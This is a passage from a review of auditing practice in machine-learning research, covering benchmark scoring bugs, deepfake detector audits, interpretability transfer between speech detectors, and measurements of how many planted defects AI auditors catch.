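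Opoku and Banahene also broke their rule against extra training runs, after promising to report every run. The original run had the largest deep-paraphrase effect of the four, so the extra runs weakened their headline result. They now recommend that researchers state the number of runs in advance, because a ban on extra runs also prevents replication.

### Positive controls with faults of their own

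A positive control can also fail because the planted effect is not what the researchers think it is. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) audited AI classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They used an image generator with an adjustable setting for each of seven features that doctors look for. They changed one setting at a time and recorded the classifier's response to estimate which features influence it. As positive controls, they trained classifiers to each detect a single known feature, which the audit then had to identify.

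The audit identified pigmentation but not the blue-whitish veil, a hazy film over part of a lesion, which made the audit invalid under a rule fixed in advance. Rahman and colleagues traced the failure to the control. Hardly any images showed a clear veil, so the "high" and "low" groups they had used for training differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The control classifier had probably learned to detect vessels more than veils, and the audit found a strong response to vessels. A rival method passed the same control, but only because its examples of veils came from the same labels and shared the confound. A faulty positive control can therefore make an unsound method pass as well as make a sound one fail.

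The team built new controls from pairs of images that differed strongly in one feature and very little in the other six. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 controls. The controls covered four features but not the veil, so nobody knows whether the audit can detect a classifier that relies on veils.

Planted effects should also come in several sizes. *SignalAudit-QD* (2026), a study of forecasts about AI-related search queries, planted effects of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 points. Its software recovered only the largest, so its null results provide almost no evidence about small effects.

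Planted faults can also easily be too obvious. *We Fixed the Scorer First* tested its scorer on 12 false statements, made by altering true statements about defects in code. The researchers predicted in a sealed record that the scorer would reject 40% to 75% of them, but it rejected all 12. Six of the statements said that the code was correct, so the scorer could reject those by their form without reading the code.

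### A ratio for testing benchmarks

Li and colleagues audited benchmarks by editing the questions and checking whether scores changed only when they should. They used three kinds of edits. Format edits change features such as capitalization or option labels. Semantic edits reword a question without changing its meaning. Attribute edits change the property being tested, for example by turning a safe request into an unsafe one. On most benchmarks, a good score should depend much more on the attribute than on the format or wording.

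For each family, they calculated the average size of the change in score, ignoring its direction, and combined the three averages:

CSR = attribute change / max(format change, semantic change, 0.01)

The contrast selectivity ratio (CSR) has a minimum divisor of 0.01 to prevent division by zero. In an invented example, format edits change the score by 0.05 on average, semantic edits by 0.04 and attribute edits by 0.40. The ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8, so the benchmark seems to respond mainly to what it is meant to measure. If a bug in the audit keeps the format and semantic edits from reaching the model, their changes fall to zero and the ratio becomes 0.40/0.01 = 40, which makes the benchmark look five times as good.

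A high ratio also does not show that the scores moved in the right direction. Li and colleagues had planned a human check of this and originally called the measure the "construct sensitivity ratio". When they dropped the check, they switched to the more modest name, as their preregistration required.

The audit covered two 7-billion-parameter language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether models recognize toxic language, and XSTest tests whether they refuse harmless requests. Each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark used 200 questions.

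### Five ways the audit went wrong

Li and colleagues collected only faults that they had encountered and that readers could not have noticed in the reported numbers. They sorted these faults into five classes and did not claim the list was complete.

**Edits that never reached the scorer.** One format edit changed the labels of the answer options. The team corrected the program that displayed the questions to use the new labels, but did not update the separate file where the scorer built its own prompts. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, 100% of the scorer's edited prompts were therefore identical to the originals. A check had put the rates at 0.2% and 1.8% because it examined the display program's text, which the scorer never used. Gringras had a similar experience with BBQ data, which store the answer choices separately from the question, and detected problems only by reading the exact text that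 the models received.

An older version of the audit let the models answer freely and used a text-matching rule to extract their choices. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the rule could interpret only 44% of the answers, and the software marked the rest as wrong. If a format edit changed how the model phrased its answers, the score could change even though the model's choices had not. Li and colleagues now compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option, which requires no text matching.

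Failure rates like this are not unusual, and they can differ greatly between related models. In the tests for *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a text-matching rule failed on 97.6% of ARC-Challenge answers from the smallest EuroLLM model and on almost none from the two larger ones. Excluding unreadable answers from the score can be even worse than marking them wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a case in which excluding them raised a score from 0.2% to 100.0%.

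Sometimes the totals are enough to reveal a bug. For *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched an AI judge's verdicts for the word "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains that word, the program recorded every wrong answer as right. The researchers became suspicious when a very small model scored 100% on a trivia test.

**Scores that measured the wrong thing.** CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so Mistral's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when it meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. On TruthfulQA, the software listed all the correct answers first, and Qwen scored 1.000, which any model that preferred early options could have done. A repair introduced the third fault of this kind, on ToxiGen.

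The old software calculated bootstrap confidence intervals by resampling the original and edited questions separately. Each edited question should stay with its original, because the two are usually about equally hard and much of the variation then cancels out. One interval was 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5. This is the least well-supported case, because the interval came from a Llama model that Li and colleagues later dropped, and they never calculated it with and without pairing on the same data.

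The ratio does not suit every benchmark. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when an edit changes the demographic group in a question. Its attribute change and ratio should therefore both be close to zero, so a fair model can make the benchmark look bad. Qwen's attribute change on BBQ was exactly 0.00. This could mean that the model is perfectly fair or that the benchmark is broken. It could also mean that the model was ignoring the question, because its score of 0.34 was almost the same as guessing among three options. Fixing the software cannot show which explanation is right, because the ratio is the same in all three cases.

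### The fault that came from a repair

While repairing the edits that had no effect, Li and colleagues changed how ToxiGen was scored. The new scorer compared the model's probabilities for "toxic" and "non-toxic" as the next word. To save work, it retrieved only the 50 most likely next tokens. On most questions neither answer was among them, so the scorer gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common category.

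The scorer was mostly returning a default instead of using the model's output. Format and semantic edits could not change the default, so their measured effects were exactly zero. An attribute edit changed the correct answer while the default stayed the same, which produced an apparent effect of 0.2. The formula turned this into an impressive-looking ratio of 0.2/0.01 = 20. Li and colleagues noticed the fault only when they inspected the raw probabilities for each combination. The repaired scorer requests the probabilities of the specific tokens it needs.

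Code repairs often break something else, especially when AI agents make them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long series of requests to change a program. For every model, the most common first failure was carrying out the request but breaking something that had worked before, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) covers bugs that need changes in several places. Of 396 repairs by the agent Qwen Code, 41 (10.4%) caused new failures and another 230 made no difference.

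These figures include only damage that some test revealed. In 1,251 of the 1,329 cases in *Built on Broken Assumptions*, a test that had passed before the change failed after it. The ToxiGen fault would not have appeared in such a count, because no test covered it and the software produced normal-looking numbers. Anyone who repairs an instrument should therefore write a new test that fails on the old bug, and also check raw outputs from the repaired version for new bugs. Li and colleagues included both steps in their checklist.

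### Why none of the ten results was confirmatory

The checklist, which Li and colleagues call a gate, has six points. A result counts as confirmatory only if it passes all of them.

| Check | Requirement | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scorer's prompt unchanged, and the software can read at least 95% of answers | Partly in use |
| Better than guessing | The original score beats a simple baseline by at least two standard errors | In use |
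| Usable denominator | Format or semantic edits change the score by at least 0.02 | In use |
| Paired uncertainty | The bootstrap keeps each question with its edited versions | In use |
| Type of benchmark | The report states whether attribute edits should change the answers | Proposed |
| Safe repairs | Every scoring repair comes with a new test and an inspection of raw outputs | Proposed |

The ten combinations of model and benchmark ended up in four groups.

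| Outcome | Combinations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | Both models on CrowS-Pairs, Mistral on BBQ | Most edits never reached the scorer, or the ratio does not suit the benchmark |
| Scorer not validated | Both models on ToxiGen, Qwen on XSTest | Nobody had compared the scorer with human judgements |
| Failed a numerical check | Qwen on BBQ, Mistral on XSTest | The original score was too close to guessing |
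| Exploratory | Both models on TruthfulQA | They passed every check in use |

The denominator needs a check because a very small one can inflate the ratio. Mistral on XSTest had a ratio of 85, by far the highest of the ten, but only because format and semantic edits hardly changed the score, and it also failed the denominator check.

Two of the six checks existed only as proposals, so no result could have been confirmatory. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no conclusion about the benchmarks from it. The two TruthfulQA results, with ratios of 13.0 and 8.3 and confidence intervals far above 1, lacked only those two checks. The other eight results had problems that the two checks would not have solved. Li and colleagues separate the four groups because each calls for a different response, such as validating a scorer or choosing another measure.

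The gate's thresholds were chosen for practical rather than statistical reasons. For example, the required change of 0.02 is well below 0.07, which is two standard errors for a score near one half with 200 questions. Li and colleagues tried several other values within a modest range, and all ten results stayed in the same groups.

They also ask anyone who publishes such an audit to include a history of its faults, recording for each one what readers would have seen, how someone discovered it, whether a repair caused it, and how much the main number changed. The request is reasonable because the verdict changed for seven of their ten combinations after the repairs, and a reader who saw only the final table would not know how unstable the earlier numbers were.

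The average attribute change on TruthfulQA was 1.000 for both models, which means that every attribute edit to all 200 questions reversed the score, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Models are rarely this consistent, especially when they answer only about half the original questions correctly. A scorer that swapped the right and wrong answers while the model's choices stayed the same would produce this pattern. An earlier version of the edit did swap the labels, and Li and colleagues report that they replaced it with a rewritten question. Comparing the model's choices before and after a few dozen edits would show whether the replacement works.

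## Two deepfake-detector studies: auditing a negative result and retesting findings on a second model

Most of the audits so far challenged results that their authors liked. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, Aliyev and Rustamov (August 2026) instead audited why their new fake-video detector had lost to a simpler one, and traced the loss to the way they had trained it. In *Watching the Wrong Thing*, Gavin Lee (August 2026) worked out how one fake-speech detector classifies audio, then repeated the analysis on a related detector and found that only three of nine findings replicated cleanly.

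### A detector that lost to its own backbone

Fake faces can leave traces in the fine detail of an image, but video compression discards fine detail. Aliyev and Rustamov designed a detector called CAFRL to work on compressed video. It starts from EfficientNet-B0, a small image network, and adds two streams that analyse the image's frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns). Another component estimates how heavily the video is compressed and reweights the frequencies accordingly. During training, an adversarial loss penalises the network for encoding the compression level.

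Aliyev and Rustamov next planned a long series of ablations, runs that each remove one component. They would skip these if the strongest baseline beat CAFRL on heavily compressed video, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. Because the rule applied to whichever baseline was strongest rather than to a particular model, it also covered a control they built later.

That control was the plain EfficientNet-B0. Despite having only a third of CAFRL's parameters, it scored 95.9 (AUC times 100) at the heaviest compression level, while CAFRL scored 92.2. Its lead of 3.66 points had an interval from 2.0 to 5.4. Cancelling the ablations after the gate failed, as in Xun's staged experiment, saved about 270 hours of training.

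### What the controls had already ruled out

Differences in training compression could have made CAFRL's frequency analysis look more useful than it was. The usual protocol trains a detector at one light compression level, but CAFRL trained on several. Aliyev and Rustamov trained three published detectors the usual way, and these scored between 76.8 and 86.6 on heavily compressed video. Compared with those detectors alone, CAFRL's 92.2 would have suggested that frequency analysis helped a great deal. But the plain network, which trained on the same mixture of levels as CAFRL and used no frequency analysis, scored even higher.

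They checked two other confounds during the experiment. An early baseline, Xception, had 20.8 million parameters and had trained on more heavily altered images than CAFRL. Without the extra alterations, its score fell only from 96.8 to 96.3. CAFRL also lost to the plain network, which had 4.0 million parameters, so size did not explain the loss either. Aliyev and Rustamov write that the two confounds "would each have flipped the headline", but their numbers don't support this, since CAFRL lost with or without each one.

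The controls therefore used the same data and image alterations as CAFRL, which had the advantage in size, but they did not match its learning rates, training schedule or extra losses.

### The audit of the explanation

Before the audit, Aliyev and Rustamov thought they knew why CAFRL had lost. They had tried a version that computes

output = spatial score + γ × frequency score

where the network learns γ, starting from zero. Training drove γ back to almost nothing, and they concluded that the network had freely discarded the frequency information.

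They then used AI tools to audit their work in four passes, each limited to one kind of failure. They directed the passes themselves, with no separate auditor. The audit reproduced every headline number exactly but found eight defects, four of which had put the frequency streams at a disadvantage.

One defect was in the equation, which causes the correction that reaches the frequency stream from the labels to be multiplied by γ during training. If γ is close to zero, the stream learns almost nothing from the labels, so it stays useless and training does not increase γ. In the original run, γ reached 0.135, then fell to 0.003 when the training schedule moved on to compressed video. The network was stuck in this state, so the low γ did not show that the frequency information was unhelpful.

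The other three defects were in the training recipe and the design. CAFRL's backbone had one-twentieth of the plain network's learning rate and was frozen for the first ten epochs. When the compressed phase began, an extra loss was 40 to 120 times as large as the loss for telling real from fake. CAFRL took its spatial information from an intermediate layer of the backbone and ignored the final layer.

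For each retest, Aliyev and Rustamov wrote the decision rule before the run but after the audit, when they already knew the original results.

| Detector | Training recipe | Score, heavy compression |
|---|---|---|
| CAFRL | CAFRL's | 92.2 |
| CAFRL without the adversarial loss | CAFRL's | 91.9 |
| The same components | Plain network's | 95.9 |
| Frequency streams on the full backbone | Plain network's | 96.5 |
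| Plain network | Plain network's | 95.9 |

Changing the recipe recovered 3.96 points (interval 2.3 to 5.7). Aliyev and Rustamov later reversed the changes one at a time, and only the backbone's learning rate had a clear effect. Restoring the old rate lowered performance by 3.06 points (interval 1.4 to 4.9) on two new training runs. They did not test the changes in combination, so this doesn't rule out effects from the others.

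### The smaller negative that survived

These frequency streams made no detectable difference in the retest, so the results do not support the claim that frequency analysis makes the detector worse. Over three training runs each, the two retested versions differed from the plain network by −0.02 and +0.53 points, and the intervals for both differences included zero.

This null result is limited too. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 to 1.7 points, so it could have missed the 1.4-point gain found in the fairest published test of a frequency component. The recipe also came from the plain network, and nobody tuned it for the frequency streams. A classifier that used only those streams scored 85.3, so they carry information about fakes. Perhaps the backbone already has that information, or the detector combines the backbone and the streams badly.

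The audit's conclusion that the evaluation was fully symmetric was wrong, because Aliyev and Rustamov had scored the frequency versions using a running average of their weights and the plain network using its raw weights. When they applied the same rule to all of them in a later revision, the frequency versions' gain of 0.53 became a deficit of 0.72. The interval still included zero, so the negative result stood, but the estimate no longer favoured frequency analysis.

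For the same revision, they registered five tests before doing 15 new runs. One test added the adversarial loss back to the better recipe, which raised the score by 0.87 points. The interval, 0.02 to 1.88, just excluded zero, but the p-value was 0.084 after correction for five tests. They reported no detectable difference, though a result this borderline doesn't show that the loss is useless.

Two other tests measured the effect of compression in the training data. Training on real H.264 video, the format of the test videos, beat training on JPEG images with the same average distortion by 7.5 points. Including the heaviest compression level added 1.9 points. These gains may apply only to similar videos. On part of another dataset, DFDC, the plain network scored 11.7 points lower when trained on several compression levels than when trained on one.

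### Why audit a null result, and who can afford it

A fault in an experiment often weakens a real effect, so the researchers see a null result. A false null result is also less likely to be corrected later than a false positive one. Other teams may discover that a method doesn't work when they try to build on it, but few will spend weeks on one that has reportedly failed. If Aliyev and Rustamov had published their first explanation, they would have discouraged work on frequency analysis because of a badly chosen learning rate.

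If a result is positive, the auditor should ask whether the baseline was too weak, and if it is negative, whether the new method was tested fairly. Aliyev and Rustamov cite a review of machine learning for fluid dynamics (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which found that 79% of papers claiming to beat standard methods had used weak baselines.

This is risky because Aliyev and Rustamov had a motive to rescue their own detector. They limited their freedom by writing the rules before the retests, and they reported a tie even though the last version in the table might have tempted them to claim a win.

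The audit and retests took about 35 hours of training on a machine with two A100 GPUs, and the confirmation runs took about 31. The total is about a quarter of the 270 hours saved, but that saving came from the gate, not the audit. The audit showed that the gate had fired because of a faulty recipe. Stopping was still the right decision, because ablations under that recipe would mostly have measured its faults.

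A small team may reasonably decide that it can't spare the time for a full audit. The figures cover only training time, not the researchers' own hours, and leave out the 15 later runs. An audit can also keep growing, because each repair can lead to another test. But the most useful steps here were quick. Comparing the two sets of training settings needs no GPU, and one CAFRL run takes about 7.5 hours. The first retrained version had already closed the gap, and the confirmation runs changed little. A team with little time could compare the settings, retrain once, and call its negative result provisional. Aliyev and Rustamov have also added an automatic warning to their code for any extra loss more than ten times the size of the main one, and this check takes negligible compute.

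### Confidence against internal signals

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds tests whether the result was due to chance. Lee's study tested a different alternative explanation, that an interpretability finding is true of one trained network but gives little evidence about others of its kind.

Lee had planned to build a monitor for adversarial audio, which is audio altered slightly to fool a detector. Lee hypothesized that the detector's internal activations would reveal its mistakes better than its confidence would. The first detector, AASIST, has about 298,000 parameters. It passes sound through 70 fixed filters, then through a spectral branch for frequencies and a temporal branch for time. The branches produce 160 numbers, which a linear readout turns into a verdict.

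The confidence scores looked uninformative at first because Lee had examined only successful attacks. An attack succeeds when it pushes the detector to the wrong verdict, so Lee had selected the test cases using the same score being tested. Confidence predicted AASIST's natural errors with an AUC of 0.954, while the best internal signal reached only 0.659, so the original hypothesis was wrong for familiar data.

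Confidence did fail to predict errors on genuine recordings from a newer collection. AASIST rejected about 70% of them, with an average confidence of 0.93 in those rejections. The AUC for predicting errors across all recordings in the collection was 0.656, which looks mediocre but usable. Among genuine recordings alone it was 0.339, worse than guessing, so sending only uncertain cases to a human would have missed most of these errors.

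Lee also had to weaken the claims about the monitor. It separated attacked recordings from untouched ones with an AUC of 0.987, but this fell to 0.851 when the comparison recordings had harmless alterations such as added noise or MP3 compression. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught about 61% of attacks.

### Nine findings on a second detector

The second detector, SSL-AASIST, has the same design as the first from the two branches onwards and was trained on the same labelled recordings. Its front end is a large pretrained speech encoder, which brings the detector's total to 318 million parameters.

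| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does confidence predict errors on familiar data? | Yes | Yes | Transferred |
| Does evidence of a fake survive inside after a successful attack? | Yes, on familiar data | Yes, on familiar data | Transferred |
| Does a single direction control the verdict? | Yes | Yes | Transferred |
| Can attacks easily make genuine speech look fake? | Yes | Only on unfamiliar data | Conditional |
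| Which branch carries the verdict? | Both equally | Temporal | Inverted |
| Which numbers drive the readout? | Averages and master nodes | Maxima | Inverted |
| Why does it fail on unfamiliar data? | Lost information | Misplaced threshold | Inverted |
| Can an attacker avoid the monitored site? | Can be tested | Monitored and causal sites coincide | Lost its meaning |
| Which frequencies carry the evidence? | No single one | It has no frequency axis | Lost its meaning |

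**A direction that controls the verdict transferred to the second model.** Lee subtracted AASIST's average activations for genuine speech from its average for fake speech. Adding this difference to the spectral branch for a genuine recording cut the detector's probability that the speech was genuine from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting it for a fake recording raised the probability from 0.107 to 0.885. Random directions of the same length had little effect. SSL-AASIST also has such a direction, but in its temporal branch instead of its spectral one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes a match in function from a match in position, and only the function transferred here.

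The evidence for the first transferred finding is weak because SSL-AASIST made only seven errors on the familiar data, which Lee concedes is too few to measure well.

While studying the directions, Lee also revised a claim about probes. A probe on AASIST's spectral branch told fake from genuine speech with 98.8% accuracy, yet pushing the activations along the probe's own direction left the verdict unchanged. The likely reason is that such a probe learns roughly

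w ≈ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the class averages and Σ describes how the activations vary. In an invented example with two independent features, the first differs by 1 between the classes and has a variance of 100, while the second differs by 0.1 and has a variance of 0.01. The difference in averages is (1, 0.1), but the probe's weights are (0.01, 10). The probe relies almost entirely on the second feature because it is less noisy. If the rest of the network uses the first, moving along the probe's direction does nothing.

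Lee first treated this as a general result, then repeated the test at other sites and in the second detector. Lee reports that the probe's direction had no effect in 2 of 6 valid tests and a weaker effect in the others, although the published table lists only 5 valid tests.

On familiar recordings, SSL-AASIST resisted attempts to make genuine speech look fake much better than AASIST did, but on the newer collection, nearly all such attacks succeeded against both detectors.

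**Inverted: the evidence behind the readout.** The 160 numbers form five blocks of 32: the maxima and averages from each branch, and the "master nodes", which collect information from both. Because the readout is linear, the average gap between its scores for genuine and fake speech splits exactly into five parts:

gap = v₁·m₁ + v₂·m₂ + v₃·m₃ + v₄·m₄ + v₅·m₅

For each block, m is the difference in average activations between genuine and fake speech, and v is the difference between the readout's weights for the two verdicts. In AASIST, the master nodes contributed 5.92 of a total gap of 20.46, or 29%, and the maxima contributed 8%. In SSL-AASIST, the master nodes contributed 1.27 of 18.60, or 7%, and the maxima contributed 62%. Lee trusts this inversion most because it involves no probe or approximation.

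"Inverted" is too strong a description of how the branch results differ between the two detectors. Lee used activation patching between recordings of opposite classes, one branch at a time, and subtracted the effect of patching in random numbers with the same mean and spread. In AASIST, the spectral and temporal branches had nearly equal effects, 0.312 and 0.306. In SSL-AASIST, the spectral branch's effect was only 0.008, while the temporal branch's was 0.250. The subtraction mattered a great deal, because the temporal branch's raw effect in SSL-AASIST was 0.895 and random numbers alone produced an effect of 0.645.

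The third inversion matters in practice because SSL-AASIST mostly needs a new threshold, while AASIST probably needs retraining. On the newer collection, SSL-AASIST got 28.7% of recordings wrong, and moving its decision threshold cut this to 4.2%. The same change reduced AASIST's error only from 37.4% to 28.9%. Refitting AASIST's readout brought it down to 23.0%, and a probe on the 160 numbers confirmed that much of the information was already gone.

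Each spectral node in AASIST corresponds to a known frequency band, so Lee tested which frequencies carry the evidence by replacing the nodes one at a time. The largest effect from a single node was only 0.038, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for all of them together, so no single band carries the evidence. The corresponding parts of SSL-AASIST are abstract combinations that don't map to frequencies, so the question of which frequencies matter doesn't apply to that model.

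### What two similar detectors can show

A single failed transfer refutes the claim that a finding holds for every detector with this back end. Lee's comparison found several failed transfers between two detectors similar enough that transfer should have been fairly easy.

Lee stresses that the comparison does not give a transfer rate. Lee chose the nine questions, some overlap, and two had no answer in the second model. The comparison also can't show why the findings changed, because SSL-AASIST has a different front end and was also trained on artificially distorted recordings. Its encoder had been trained on the speech collection that supplied the newer test set's genuine recordings, which may explain part of its advantage on that set.

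Other work suggests that the back end also affects which cues a detector relies on. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors with the same front end, the pretrained encoder WavLM, and different back ends. The three performed about equally well but relied on different cues, including non-speech regions, flaws in particular speech sounds and the integrity of the spectrum.

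Findings about language models may transfer better between models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred three tools, including a direction that controls refusals, between 110 pairs of language models. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's on unlabelled prompts, and the success of the transfer depended on which prompts they used. This is compatible with Lee's result, because the map can locate the matching direction wherever it lies in the second model, while several of Lee's questions were about whether the same component does the same job in both models.

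Whether a finding transfers may also depend on the stage of processing it describes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that activations in different language models are similar before the models settle on an answer (0.875, where 1 means identical structure) and much less similar afterwards (0.274). It predicts that findings about how models process their input will transfer, but that findings about reasoning in late layers mostly won't. Lee's inversions in the branches and the readout are also late in the network, though two detectors are too few to establish a pattern.

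Lee's comparison also lacks a baseline for how much two separately trained copies of the same detector would differ. Trott examined nine training runs for each of four sizes of a small language model. Attention to the preceding word appeared at about the same point in training in every run, but the position of the components responsible varied. Lee reports little variation between seeds, but used public detectors that were already trained, so the seeds probably changed the sample of recordings rather than the training.

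Lee plans to add a third detector and a test set without the overlap in genuine speech. Retraining AASIST from several random starts would also be useful. If the master nodes' share of the evidence ranged from 7% to 29% among those copies, chance in training could by itself explain the cleanest of the three inversions.

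## How many flaws auditors catch

To measure an auditor's recall, the share of real flaws it flags, researchers need a complete list of the flaws. Nobody had such a list for the experiments described so far, so the number of flaws those audits missed is unknown. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong solved this problem by giving AI auditors short programs that a computer could check for correctness by running them.

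### Programs sorted by hidden tests

Dong used 540 problems from two public programming benchmarks. Each problem has a written specification, some visible tests and a larger set of hidden ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each problem after seeing the specification and visible tests. The solutions were labeled by test results alone, without any model's judgment. Those that passed both sets of tests counted as correct, and those that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective. This produced 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones, of which Dong sampled 150.

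The main auditor was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It received the specification, the visible tests and the program, and graded each finding as blocking or advisory. A program counted as flagged if at least one finding was blocking. None of the defects made a visible test fail, so they were harder to find than a typical bug.

### Why eight readings are worth much less than eight

One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together flagged 30.0%, and they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching any given defect, eight would have caught

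1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ = 1 − 0.893⁸ = 59.6%

The calculation fails because some defects are much easier to catch than others. Suppose each reading has a 34.5% chance of catching each of the easiest 31% of defects and no chance of catching the rest. One reading would then catch 0.31 × 0.345 = 10.7% of defects on average, and eight would catch 0.31 × (1 − 0.655⁸) = 30.0%, which matches both results. By the later readings, most defects would be either already caught or impossible to catch.

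The eighth reading added 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 under this invented split, because 17 of the 110 defects turned up in exactly one of the eight readings. Many of the real defects evidently have a small chance of detection. Dong had decided beforehand to call the curve flat only if the last reading added less than one point, and therefore reports diminishing returns but no ceiling.

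False alarms also recur on the same programs. Dong's figures imply that a single reading flags about 4.5% of correct programs. Eight independent readings would together flag about 31%, but the actual figure is 16.0%.

Even so, a user of this auditor would see mostly false alarms, because defective programs are rare. Among all 1,020 programs, eight readings would flag 33 defective ones and about 146 correct ones, so only 18% of the flagged programs would be defective. The auditor would also flag some of those for the wrong reason. In the one reading whose findings Dong had archived, it commented on nine defective programs, and AI raters judged that it had described the actual failure in five to seven of them.

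### Defects that every reading missed

Across twenty readings, three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5) did not flag 57 of the 110 defects. Two AI raters concluded that for 44 of these, the specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. An auditor can't reliably recognise a wrong answer if nothing it has read specifies the right one, and rereading the same text does not supply the missing information.

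Dong tested this explanation on 32 of the 44 programs. For each program, a model saw the failing inputs but not the expected outputs, and added a rule to the specification. The auditor then correctly diagnosed 9 of the 32 defects, compared with none when it had the original specification or a placebo addition of the same length. In the other 23 cases, and only in those, the model had guessed a rule that contradicted the hidden tests.

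The result fits the explanation, but the nine successes came from only five problems, and a test that treats each problem as one observation gives p = 0.0625. The raters' verdict is also uncertain, because an earlier classification attributed most of the same misses to inputs that the visible tests didn't cover, and one of the raters was the AI agent that designed and ran the studies. Further readings flagged some of these programs, so auditors can sometimes catch a defect despite the missing information. Still, some of the misses are probably due to poor specification rather than poor auditing. The auditor of an experiment has the same difficulty if the plan doesn't specify how a measure should behave.

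### Higher recall at a price

The share of defects flagged varied enormously with the auditor's instructions and with the rule for counting a flag.

| Auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, one added rule | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
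| Three models, twenty readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings, blocking findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Adding a rule to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover doubled Terra's recall and more than doubled its false alarms. The two rows for Sonnet use the same findings. Sonnet commented on most of the defective programs but rarely rated its comments as serious enough to block the code.

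An auditor that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. The table does not compare any two models at the same false-positive rate, so it does not rank them fairly. The software also ran Sonnet at a setting that makes its output nearly identical every time, so extra readings could add little.

AI reviewers of papers show a similar gap between what they mention and how they judge the work. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each paper so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores hardly fell. The paper takes these quotations as evidence that the reviewers saw the errors. That is generous, because the count includes numbers quoted in a review's summary, where a reviewer might repeat a wrong number without noticing the error.

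### Scientific code, results and data

Dong next ran three preregistered studies of scientific work. The first used steps from research problems, with numerical tests written by scientists. When the task description opened with the whole problem, eight readings by Terra flagged 87.7% of defective steps and 68.7% of correct ones. Terra sometimes objected that correct code did not solve the whole problem, though the code was meant to solve only one step.

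Dong rewrote the description to name the single step as the deliverable and left the programs unchanged. Flags on correct code fell by about half, to 36.0%, and recall fell to 72.8%, though the drop in recall is less certain than the drop in false alarms (p = 0.0625 when tested by problem). An auditor who doesn't know what a piece of work is supposed to do will raise many useless objections, and rewriting the description was an unusually easy way to reduce them.

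For the second study, Dong built 74 small reports of numerical results and a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies, the report, the results file and the program's log did not match. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, as might happen if someone had carefully fabricated a result.

| Check | Inconsistent reports flagged | Consistent fabrications flagged | Sound copies flagged |
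|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing each number to its source | 49 of 49 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| AI auditor, four readings | mixed with the tracing result | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |

The tracing program only checks that the files agree, so it cannot detect an error that they share. The AI auditor usually found the fabrications by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated a quantity as 1 where the report gave 1,000. Its finding about the fault was sound in 21 of the 23 flags, and the other two rested on wrong calculations. The auditor's own contribution on the inconsistent reports is unknown, because its prompt already contained the tracing program's findings.

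Rerunning the code did better than either, at least on faults of this kind. It exposed 70 of the 74 faulty copies. In the four it missed, a value near zero changed by less than the comparison's tolerance. A team that has the resources to rerun an analysis should do so before asking a model to read it.

The third study used tables of physical measurements, 140 clean and 140 with a planted fault. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables, the AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The program flagged no clean tables and the auditor flagged four. The auditor was better at faults that require some understanding of the subject. In one table, Dong had converted an average atomic radius to another unit, and the auditor argued that atoms whose radii differ by up to 135 picometres cannot have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. But it missed all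 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which some of the target values had been shuffled, because finding these faults requires comparing many rows.

### Flags on clean items that were not clean

The auditor raised 12 flags on the 74 reports counted as sound. Dong read all 12 and found that eight were correct. Some reports said the program had run on inputs from a particular file when the inputs were actually written into its code, and others labelled a quantity as having no unit when the documentation gave one. The other four flags rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that did not exist. The false-positive rate was therefore about 5%, rather than the 16% obtained by counting all 12 flags as false.

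Trial readings had already exposed another such fault. The auditor correctly objected that no file in the package performed the run described in the report. Dong added the missing script and discarded the trial readings. If Dong had counted these flags without reading them, the false-positive rate would have reflected mistakes in building the test.

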